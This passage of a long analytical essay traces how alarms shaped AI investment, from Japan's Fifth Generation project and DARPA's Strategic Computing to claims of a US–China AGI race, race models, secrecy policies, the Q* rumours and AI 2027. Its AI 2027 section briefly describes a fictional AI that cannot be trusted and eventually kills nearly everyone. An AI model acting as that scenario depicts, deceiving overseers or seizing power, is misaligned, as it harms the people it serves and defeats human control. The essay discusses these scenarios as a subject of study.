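Many Americans learned of the plan from *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, a 1983 book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They presented the project as a bid to lead the world's computer industry and called for a national effort in response. Feigenbaum was an authority on expert systems, programs that apply the rules of thumb used by human specialists. He had co-founded companies that sold them, so he stood to gain if the government took his advice. Gizmodo's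 *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* describes the book as a must-read on Capitol Hill.

Accounts of the Fifth Generation project still tend to exaggerate its size. An encyclopaedia entry on the website of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, calls it an enormous initiative that set aside "billions" for research. The Japanese government did spend billions of yen, but this came to roughly $400 million over ten years.

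### The American response

On 28 October 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published *Strategic Computing*, its answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project. It proposed to develop "machine intelligence" and demonstrate it in three military systems: a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. DARPA budgeted $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years.

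The plan's summary does not mention Japan. In it, DARPA argued that existing computers were too inflexible for war and that recent advances in chips, parallel computers and expert systems had made something better possible. It gave the example of a radar that was supposed to track enemy aircraft automatically. The enemy, which had the same radar, sent in planes in groups of four that suddenly split up in different directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers needed several days to rewrite the software, even though the solution was simple.

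According to the EPFL entry, the Fifth Generation project inspired Strategic Computing, but Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes several causes. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already had a vision of how the technologies might fit together. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, got the money by linking that vision to President Reagan's military build-up and to Congress's fears about Japan. The Falklands War of 1982 had also shown what "smart" weapons could do to a modern navy.

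Cooper was also willing to promise particular machines. Kahn thought this was rather foolish because nobody could predict how the research would turn out, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Fear of Japan probably helped Kahn much as Richter's false announcement had helped Spitzer, by getting him a hearing and a larger budget for work he already wanted to do. DARPA would have kept funding computer research without the Fifth Generation project, but perhaps not with an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, which is Roland and Shiman's figure for the whole programme.

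### Other responses

A group of American computer and chip manufacturers set up their own research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas. Its first head was Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. The members were competitors who wanted to share the cost of long-term research that none would pay for alone. In 1984 MCC began Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense as a huge collection of facts and rules. A separate company took over Cyc in the 1990s, and MCC's members voted to close MCC in 2000.

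The British government asked John Alvey of British Telecom to chair a committee on how to respond to the Japanese plans. The Alvey programme began in 1983 with about £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. It covered chips, software engineering, expert systems and how people interact with computers. Universities and companies got used to working together, but the programme did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer.

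The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, started in 1984 with a planned budget of about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) over five years, half of it from companies. Japan's plan was less of a reason for this programme, because the European Commission was already discussing joint research with large electronics firms, which worried about IBM as well as the Japanese. ESPRIT continued in several phases until 1998, long after fears of the Fifth Generation project had faded.

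### What the programmes achieved

By 1992 the Japanese institute had built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and had written a programming language and an operating system for them. It reported speeds of around 100 million inferences a second, at the bottom of its target range. The engineers had come close to building the computer they promised, but it still could not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, because machine intelligence required something other than faster logic. Japanese manufacturers had little use for the machines, since ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

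Strategic Computing ended in a similar way. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". Roland and Shiman had unusual access to the programme's people and records, though DARPA, which had commissioned their study, withdrew its support before they finished. They found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements.

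Defenders can fairly point out that these programmes produced research and trained people. DARPA funded parallel computers such as the Connection Machine, a chip-making service for university researchers, and early work on self-driving vehicles. Parallel processing has since become essential to AI, as the Japanese broadly expected. They were wrong about the software it would run, because modern systems mostly learn from data and do not depend on hand-written rules.

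How much credit the alarm deserves depends on what the money and people would otherwise have done. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead of AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because DARPA had paid for much of the early work on computer networks, its 1983 plan included money for more, and nobody could have known in advance that the web would matter so much. But it shows why a list of useful results is not enough to establish that the alarm was beneficial. The engineers who worked on expert systems would probably have done something else of value if Japan had announced nothing.

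*ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, suggests that the mixed results may also reflect obstacles nobody could have overcome then, because many of the goals were premature. If so, some of the extra money bought work that later researchers could have done more cheaply with better computers. The promises also did harm by the late 1980s, when customers for expert systems were disappointed, investors were leaving, and even AI researchers who had promised much less found it harder to get funding.

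The research programmes were probably a better use of public money than the extra missiles. Failed research projects can still train doctoral students, whereas surplus missiles have few peaceful uses and may prompt the other side to build more. But a government that justifies research by pointing to a rival, whether Japan then or China now, may copy the rival's mistakes. Strategic Computing, Alvey and many of the companies that feared Japan invested in expert systems, which relied on much the same kind of hand-written knowledge as Japan's own project.

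## Claims of a race with China to build general AI

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress called for a new Manhattan Project to build general AI before anyone else. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or general AI).

Talk of a race with China usually combines three claims: that Chinese companies are close behind American ones, that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build general AI, and that the first country to build it will gain lasting dominance. There is good evidence that Chinese companies are close, but little evidence that their government has a crash programme. Nobody can test the claim about dominance until somebody builds general AI.

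### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* listed the proposal first among its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commission also wanted the Pentagon to make the project a priority. The Commission defined general AI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet just half of this definition, so Congress could not have used the definition to tell whether the project had succeeded.

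The report is nearly 800 pages long but mentions general AI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend racing to build it. None of these passages supports Helberg's statement. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the Commission was referring to important new technologies in general, with each country ahead in some. The Commission also wrote about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company. These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the text, though they do not show that the Commission was wrong about China.

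Similar claims had been circulating for years. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that one official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. By the time the Commission reported, politicians needed little persuading. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and little interest in regulating AI companies.

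### How close Chinese companies are

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that rivalled the best American ones. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, wrote that stories of American leadership in AI "collapsed" as a result. Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, argued that while the United States pursued breakthroughs, China's emphasis on scale, speed and practical use might prove decisive.

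People who reject the rest of the race story mostly accept that Chinese AI is competitive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Chinese models had matched the performance of leading Western ones during 2024. They added that Chinese companies had set the global standard for open models, which anyone can download, and that this had influenced OpenAI's decisions about releasing models.

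American companies still make the most capable models, and they have far more money and better chips. Transformer notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Comparisons of released models can overstate or understate the gap, because a company in either country may have a better model that it has not released.

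### What the Chinese government says it is doing

American alarm about Chinese AI began with a 2017 plan by China's State Council to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan's target was a 1 trillion yuan industry, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy than preparation for a machine that would transform the world economy.

Later documents are similar. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit to a particular path. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English term. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine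 and electricity, technologies that many countries used and none monopolised.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that general AI is imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They think American companies are racing each other to build general AI and using the prospect of Chinese general AI to justify the race.

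This case relies heavily on a few people. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, so the two articles should not count as independent confirmation. Public documents also cannot rule out a secret programme. The Manhattan Project, for example, did not appear in any published American plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build general AI, and the government could decide to help them.

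However, a crash programme would be hard to hide completely. It would need an enormous number of advanced chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. During the missile gap, American analysts gave too little weight to their failure to find Soviet missile sites. Analysts who look for a Chinese crash programme and find none should become more doubtful that one exists, even if they cannot be certain.

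### Whether the winner would stay ahead

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some American officials came to believe that general AI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead great enough to secure lasting dominance. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

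The argument for racing China to build general AI only works if a small lead grows. If general AI could rapidly design better AI, a country six months ahead might soon be impossible to catch. If progress is more gradual, its rival will have much the same system six months later. The United States had the only atomic bombs for just four years, partly because Soviet spies stole the design. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek also counts against the argument, because the more easily a company can catch up, the less reason there is to expect a lead to last.

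People who favour racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes disasters more likely, that victory may be worth less than supporters think, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. An American official who assumes that China will do the same thing either way overlooks that last effect.

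*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a journal article on the website of the research firm Rhodium Group, says that none of the governments and companies competing in AI has a clear idea of what winning would look like. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* says the answer depends on whether one thinks the United States and China are in an existential struggle. Neither article shows that a decisive advantage is impossible, but a government asked for a wartime effort could reasonably want to know what it would gain by winning.

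### Can talk of a race start one?

Critics worried about the word "race" well before the Commission used it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. Both might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggested that researchers look for other ways to describe AI development that encourage cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing leaves less time to work out how to control AI and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

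Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that might become self-fulfilling. The mechanism resembles Merton's example of two nations that arm because each expects a war. American officials who believe China has a crash programme start their own, Chinese officials see it and conclude that they need one too, and the Americans take this as proof that they were right.

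There is some evidence for the early steps. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI strategy, which opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But this is only one person's remark. The prophecy would have come true only if China's leaders had started a crash programme because of what Americans believed, and the published documents do not show that they have started one.

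The usual reply is that competition exists whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry between the two countries is inevitable for now. The Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. Officials who denied all this could leave their country unprepared. The claim that China is not racing may also have been true in 2025 and become false since. American export controls or Chinese ambition could have caused that change even without the rhetoric.

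Writers can take both points seriously by saying exactly what is known. They can warn officials about real competition by saying "Chinese companies make models nearly as good as ours", without claiming that "China is racing to build general AI". The second claim implies that a hostile government has already chosen its goal, which the evidence does not establish.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could make AI more dangerous. Each team in the model has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

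A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The teams do not mind who wins if *e* = 0, while at *e* = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

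*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. It takes more risks when its lead (Δ) is narrow or its enmity towards its rival (*e*) is high.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both teams know both. Teams with no information have no reason to think the contest is close, but with full information they will sometimes find that it is. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, it can be safer for everyone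 to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. They also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is correct, but the same formulas show what might happen when it is not. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B 0.8, with enmity at 1, so A's true lead is 0.6. B knows this and can see what A does, but A may be wrong about B.

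| What A believes B's capability is | A's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.6 | A | 40% |
| 1.2 (too high) | 0.2 | A | 80% |
| 0.4 (too low) | 1.0 | B | just over 60% |

If A overestimates B, it thinks its lead is only 0.2 and gives up most of its precautions. The chance of disaster doubles, and A gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. If A underestimates B, it takes every precaution and its score falls to 0.4. B can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, which it could not have done against a well-informed opponent. Both errors are dangerous in this example, although exaggeration is worse.

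The risk also depends on enmity (*e*). If *e* is 0.5, a correctly informed A can choose complete safety, whereas an A that overestimates B as before still runs a 60 per cent risk. A campaign that exaggerates a rival's progress and also makes people hate the rival would raise the risk in both ways.

The model leaves out uncertain information, different levels of enmity between different teams and a race that unfolds over time, all of which the paper says a fuller version could include. It also assumes that the first AI is enormously powerful, which is another form of the claim about lasting dominance. Because capabilities are fixed from the start, a false alarm in the model can make team A careless, but it cannot cause the harm that Ó hÉigeartaigh fears most, which is persuading team B to join the race or spend more on it. The percentages are useful for comparing situations within the model,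 but they are not forecasts about real laboratories.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that competitors in an AI race take risks to avoid falling behind. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but increased the player's own risk, which could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers concluded that attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, and that players also responded to their opponents' choices and to the fear of falling behind. The experiment differs from real AI development because companies have lawyers, regulators and much more to lose, and because an AI disaster could hurt everyone, not only those who took the risk.

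### Decisions that cited the race

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022 and, in its last days, added a rule limiting other countries' access to American AI technology. Both measures reportedly aimed in part to keep China from building general AI first. The claim of a race probably influenced these policies, because officials who expected general AI to be decisive had a particular reason to focus on chips. But chips also matter for weapons, so some controls would have been likely anyway.

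Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the AI race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 almost certainly did not cause the decision, since Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order.

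The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, used the race to justify removing regulations, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government. OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan, and cited the race to support every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. In August 2025 one of OpenAI's founders and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund, which raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

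Sacks also cited the race as a reason to sell chips to China, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American hardware. Biden's officials had used it to justify withholding them. Since the claim of a race has been used to support opposite policies, it probably has little influence on either. Some of Trump's advisers do not believe that general AI is near, and define winning as getting the world to use American technology.

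The clearest effect may be on regulation. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the argument that the United States has left its AI companies to compete without rules largely because of its rivalry with China. On this view, regulation has to wait for an agreement between the two governments. The companies' lobbying suggests another explanation, that they would oppose regulation with or without China and cite the rivalry because it persuades policymakers in Washington.

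### The US–China dialogue

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

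The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This would be valuable if it covered what each government is trying to build. American officials could not learn from test methods whether China had a crash programme, but they might learn it from information about where its chips and data centres were.

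Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz), Trump said afterwards that it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards, but that he and Xi had not discussed what this meant. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, each government can interpret the agreement for itself, and neither can easily show that the other has broken it.

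## Speculation that draws builders and money into AI

Companies were trying to build general AI long before governments took an interest, and some of their founders acted on claims that nobody could check. These founders had heard warnings that a machine cleverer than people might kill everyone, and they feared what a rival might do with one. Investors now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, partly because of forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

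It is hard to say how much the claims mattered, because computing also got cheaper and programs began to do impressive things in public. These developments might have drawn in the same people and money anyway.

### Secrecy about untested ideas

Some AI safety groups have withheld ideas for making AI more capable before finding out whether they work, although jimrandomh's remark in the *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* thread suggests that most of these ideas won't work.

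One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and that he could not predict what else a clearer theory might make possible.

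He gave two examples of what a successful theory might be like. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, to keep track of rounding errors. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a theory like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A theory like probability theory might help people build dangerous AI sooner, and it could take five or ten years to find out which kind MIRI had.

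Some of Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders would have used them. MIRI's researchers also said they thought more freely at closed retreats, because they could have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. Soares expected that keeping research private would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

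Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least produce data about the consequences of such a policy. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find a new foundation for AI that did not rely on the usual training methods, had "largely failed". Secrecy may have helped MIRI reach this result sooner, or it may have kept away someone who could have spotted the problem in 2018. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the ideas were.

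In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for alignment researchers to share a policy on publishing results. She was less worried about the public than about other AI researchers, who might use a dangerous result. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020) quotes her main points. She thought a result that brought general AI closer could still be worth publishing if it made a good outcome more likely. She expected researchers to publish most results, because no group was likely to reach safe general AI alone at that stage. She thought the case for secrecy would become stronger once one group had a real chance of reaching it.

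In July 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a policy that sorted projects into secret, private and public. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities was to start as secret. Only named people could know about a secret project, because a secret is less likely to be kept as more people know it. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is *p*ⁿ. For 30 people, this is 74 per cent if *p* is 99 per cent, 21 per cent if *p* is 95 per cent and 4 per cent if *p* is 90 per cent.

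Conjecture also told its staff not to reveal that it was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training AI faster. Because the technique is already public, the risk lies in drawing attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The rule could also prevent harm when an idea doesn't work, because a competitor who heard of Conjecture's interest might waste months on it.

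These policies probably did not change the speed of AI development much. Other AI researchers were publishing freely, and large companies had far more computing power for experiments. Some of those companies have since become more secretive too. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on capabilities, to avoid speeding up AI. Both also have competitors, which would be reason enough to publish less.

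### Warnings that recruited builders

Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that AI could kill everyone. On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the message, in which Altman said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in general AI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

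Altman was partly teasing a critic and was not writing careful history, but some of his message is accurate. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped to start. Thiel had also given money to MIRI.

The evidence about OpenAI is better because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024 and the case made many early emails public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers, and a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world.

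That November, according to emails OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk was still worried about Google after OpenAI had opened. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

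These emails are more reliable than what Musk said at the trial, when he needed to persuade a jury that he had given money to a charity and that Altman had betrayed it. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", apparently for putting people before machines. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not settle the history (Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026)).

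Musk also wanted control of OpenAI, and fear of Google helped his case. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he argued that OpenAI's only hope of rivalling Google was to join Tesla, his car company.

Google led in AI in 2015, but it was speculation that general AI would come soon enough to matter and that whoever built it first could rule everyone else. People who believed this and distrusted Google had a reason to start a competitor, much as American officials later had a reason to race China.

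OpenAI's competition grew after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google was soon rushing out its own chatbot, and investors were looking for the next OpenAI. A month before the release, Altman had told the board in an email, quoted by Willison (2026), that the company's approach helped to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and made it harder for new efforts to get funded.

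Google and others would have built large language models without these warnings. Neural networks had been winning image recognition contests since 2012, thanks largely to cheap graphics chips, and in 2017 Google's researchers published the design ChatGPT is based on. But Google had been slow to release its own chatbots. The warnings probably made the public race start earlier, perhaps by a year or more, by helping to create a competitor with less to lose. Altman still overstated Yudkowsky's role when he said "more than anyone else", since chip designers and the researchers who got neural networks to work did more.

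The same warnings also created much of the field of AI safety, in which MIRI did early work on problems such as how to make an AI accept correction. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* credits the warnings with millions of dollars in donations and many career changes. Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the field to keep growing but thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and effort they had attracted.

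This research is hard to weigh against the harm because some of it also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, which was a large part of its appeal. The warnings did more good than harm only if the safety research will matter more than the time lost to a faster race, and nobody can yet show that it will.

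### The rumours about Q*

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that, before the dismissal, several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The report linked the letter to a project called Q*, which some people at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough towards general AI. With a lot of computing power, the system could solve some maths problems at a schoolchild's level.

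Reuters relied on unnamed sources, had not seen the letter and could not verify what the system could do. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm's review had found that the dismissal did not result from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review and published only a summary, but no better evidence has emerged that Q* caused the crisis.

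People outside OpenAI tried to work out what Q* was from its name. "Q" suggested Q-learning, a method in which a program learns how valuable each possible action is, and the star suggested A*, a standard method of finding the shortest route. Some guessed that OpenAI had combined the two so that a language model could search through possible steps in a proof. In June 2024 Chaojie Wang and colleagues published a method of this kind, also called Q*. Whether or not it resembled OpenAI's system, it improved the scores of several small models on mathematics and programming tests.

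In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the project's first product, the model o1. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. The rumours therefore had a real advance behind them, although o1 was not general AI and did not threaten humanity.

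The guesses about search were less successful. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it reported that it had tried a form of search but could not make it work well at scale. R1 instead learned mainly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check. Anyone who spent 2024 building elaborate search systems because of a name may have wasted some effort, though nobody has measured how much.

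Most of this work would have gone ahead without the leak. In May 2023, six months before outsiders heard of Q*, OpenAI published research on checking each step of a mathematical solution. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore the "nonsense" about Q* and said that nearly every top laboratory was already trying to make language models plan. Competitors got much better evidence from the release of o1 than from the rumours, because they could use the model and see that working longer on a problem improved its answers.

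Rumours continued after o1. In January 2025, a story that OpenAI had secretly achieved general AI spread on the social network X. Altman denied it and told people to expect much less, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). A denial does little to persuade people who already believe the company is hiding something, as the US Navy found with the *Nautilus*. OpenAI could have refuted the Q* story more convincingly by letting outsiders test the system, but that would have shown its competitors what it was working on.

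### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By late 2027 the company has a system far more capable than any person and sees signs that it can't be trusted. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and gets the AI under control, though a few people end up with enormous power.

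Critics said the scenario might help bring about the race it described. Saffron Huang, a researcher who studies the social effects of AI, argued that by making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, the authors had made them more likely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, thought such stories served as marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that general AI is close.

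AI 2027 says that it is a prediction, not a recommendation. It invites other people to write more hopeful scenarios, and does not endorse many of the choices people make even in its slower ending. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses its writers of wanting a race. It is less reassuring about the effect on readers, who may believe the dates but not the danger. Someone who thinks AI will soon be decisive and also easy to control has a strong reason to hurry to build it.

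J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, took the point about rivalry seriously. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. He could easily have held this view before reading it, since many American politicians did.

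*AI 2027* can't have caused the largest investment plans of the time. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, in January 2025, more than two months before the scenario appeared. The scenario may have helped companies raise money afterwards, but they also had products and customers to show investors.

AI 2027 made predictions specific enough to check. In February 2026 its authors graded the ones for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had never been certain of 2027, and by publication his best guess for general AI had already moved to 2028. Readers who remember only the title may have missed that, and those planning around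 2027 had less reason to do so once the grades were published.

### Investment as a bet on future capabilities

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, citing figures compiled by the Financial Times, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres and other long-term assets, 77 per cent more than in 2025. A company that buys an AI chip has only a few years to earn back the cost before the chip is out of date. Its managers therefore need to forecast what AI will be able to do by then and what customers will pay for it.

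LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* argues that people have overestimated AI's capabilities and effects, and that this has produced a historically large bubble. It presents the bubble as the most urgent danger from AI and calls on policymakers to resist the industry's hype. If this is right, false claims about AI could hurt many people who never believed them, since people can lose their jobs and pensions in a crash even if they own no AI shares.

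Economists disagree about how to recognise a bubble before it bursts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, start from a common way of dividing up a share price:

*p* = *f* + *b*

Here *p* is the logarithm of the price, *f* is the part that reflects expected dividends, and *b* is the bubble, the extra that buyers pay because they expect to sell for more later. For a bubble to last, buyers must expect it to grow by a factor of 1/ρ each year, where ρ is about 0.97 for American shares. A widely used test therefore checks for "explosive" prices, which rise faster and faster.

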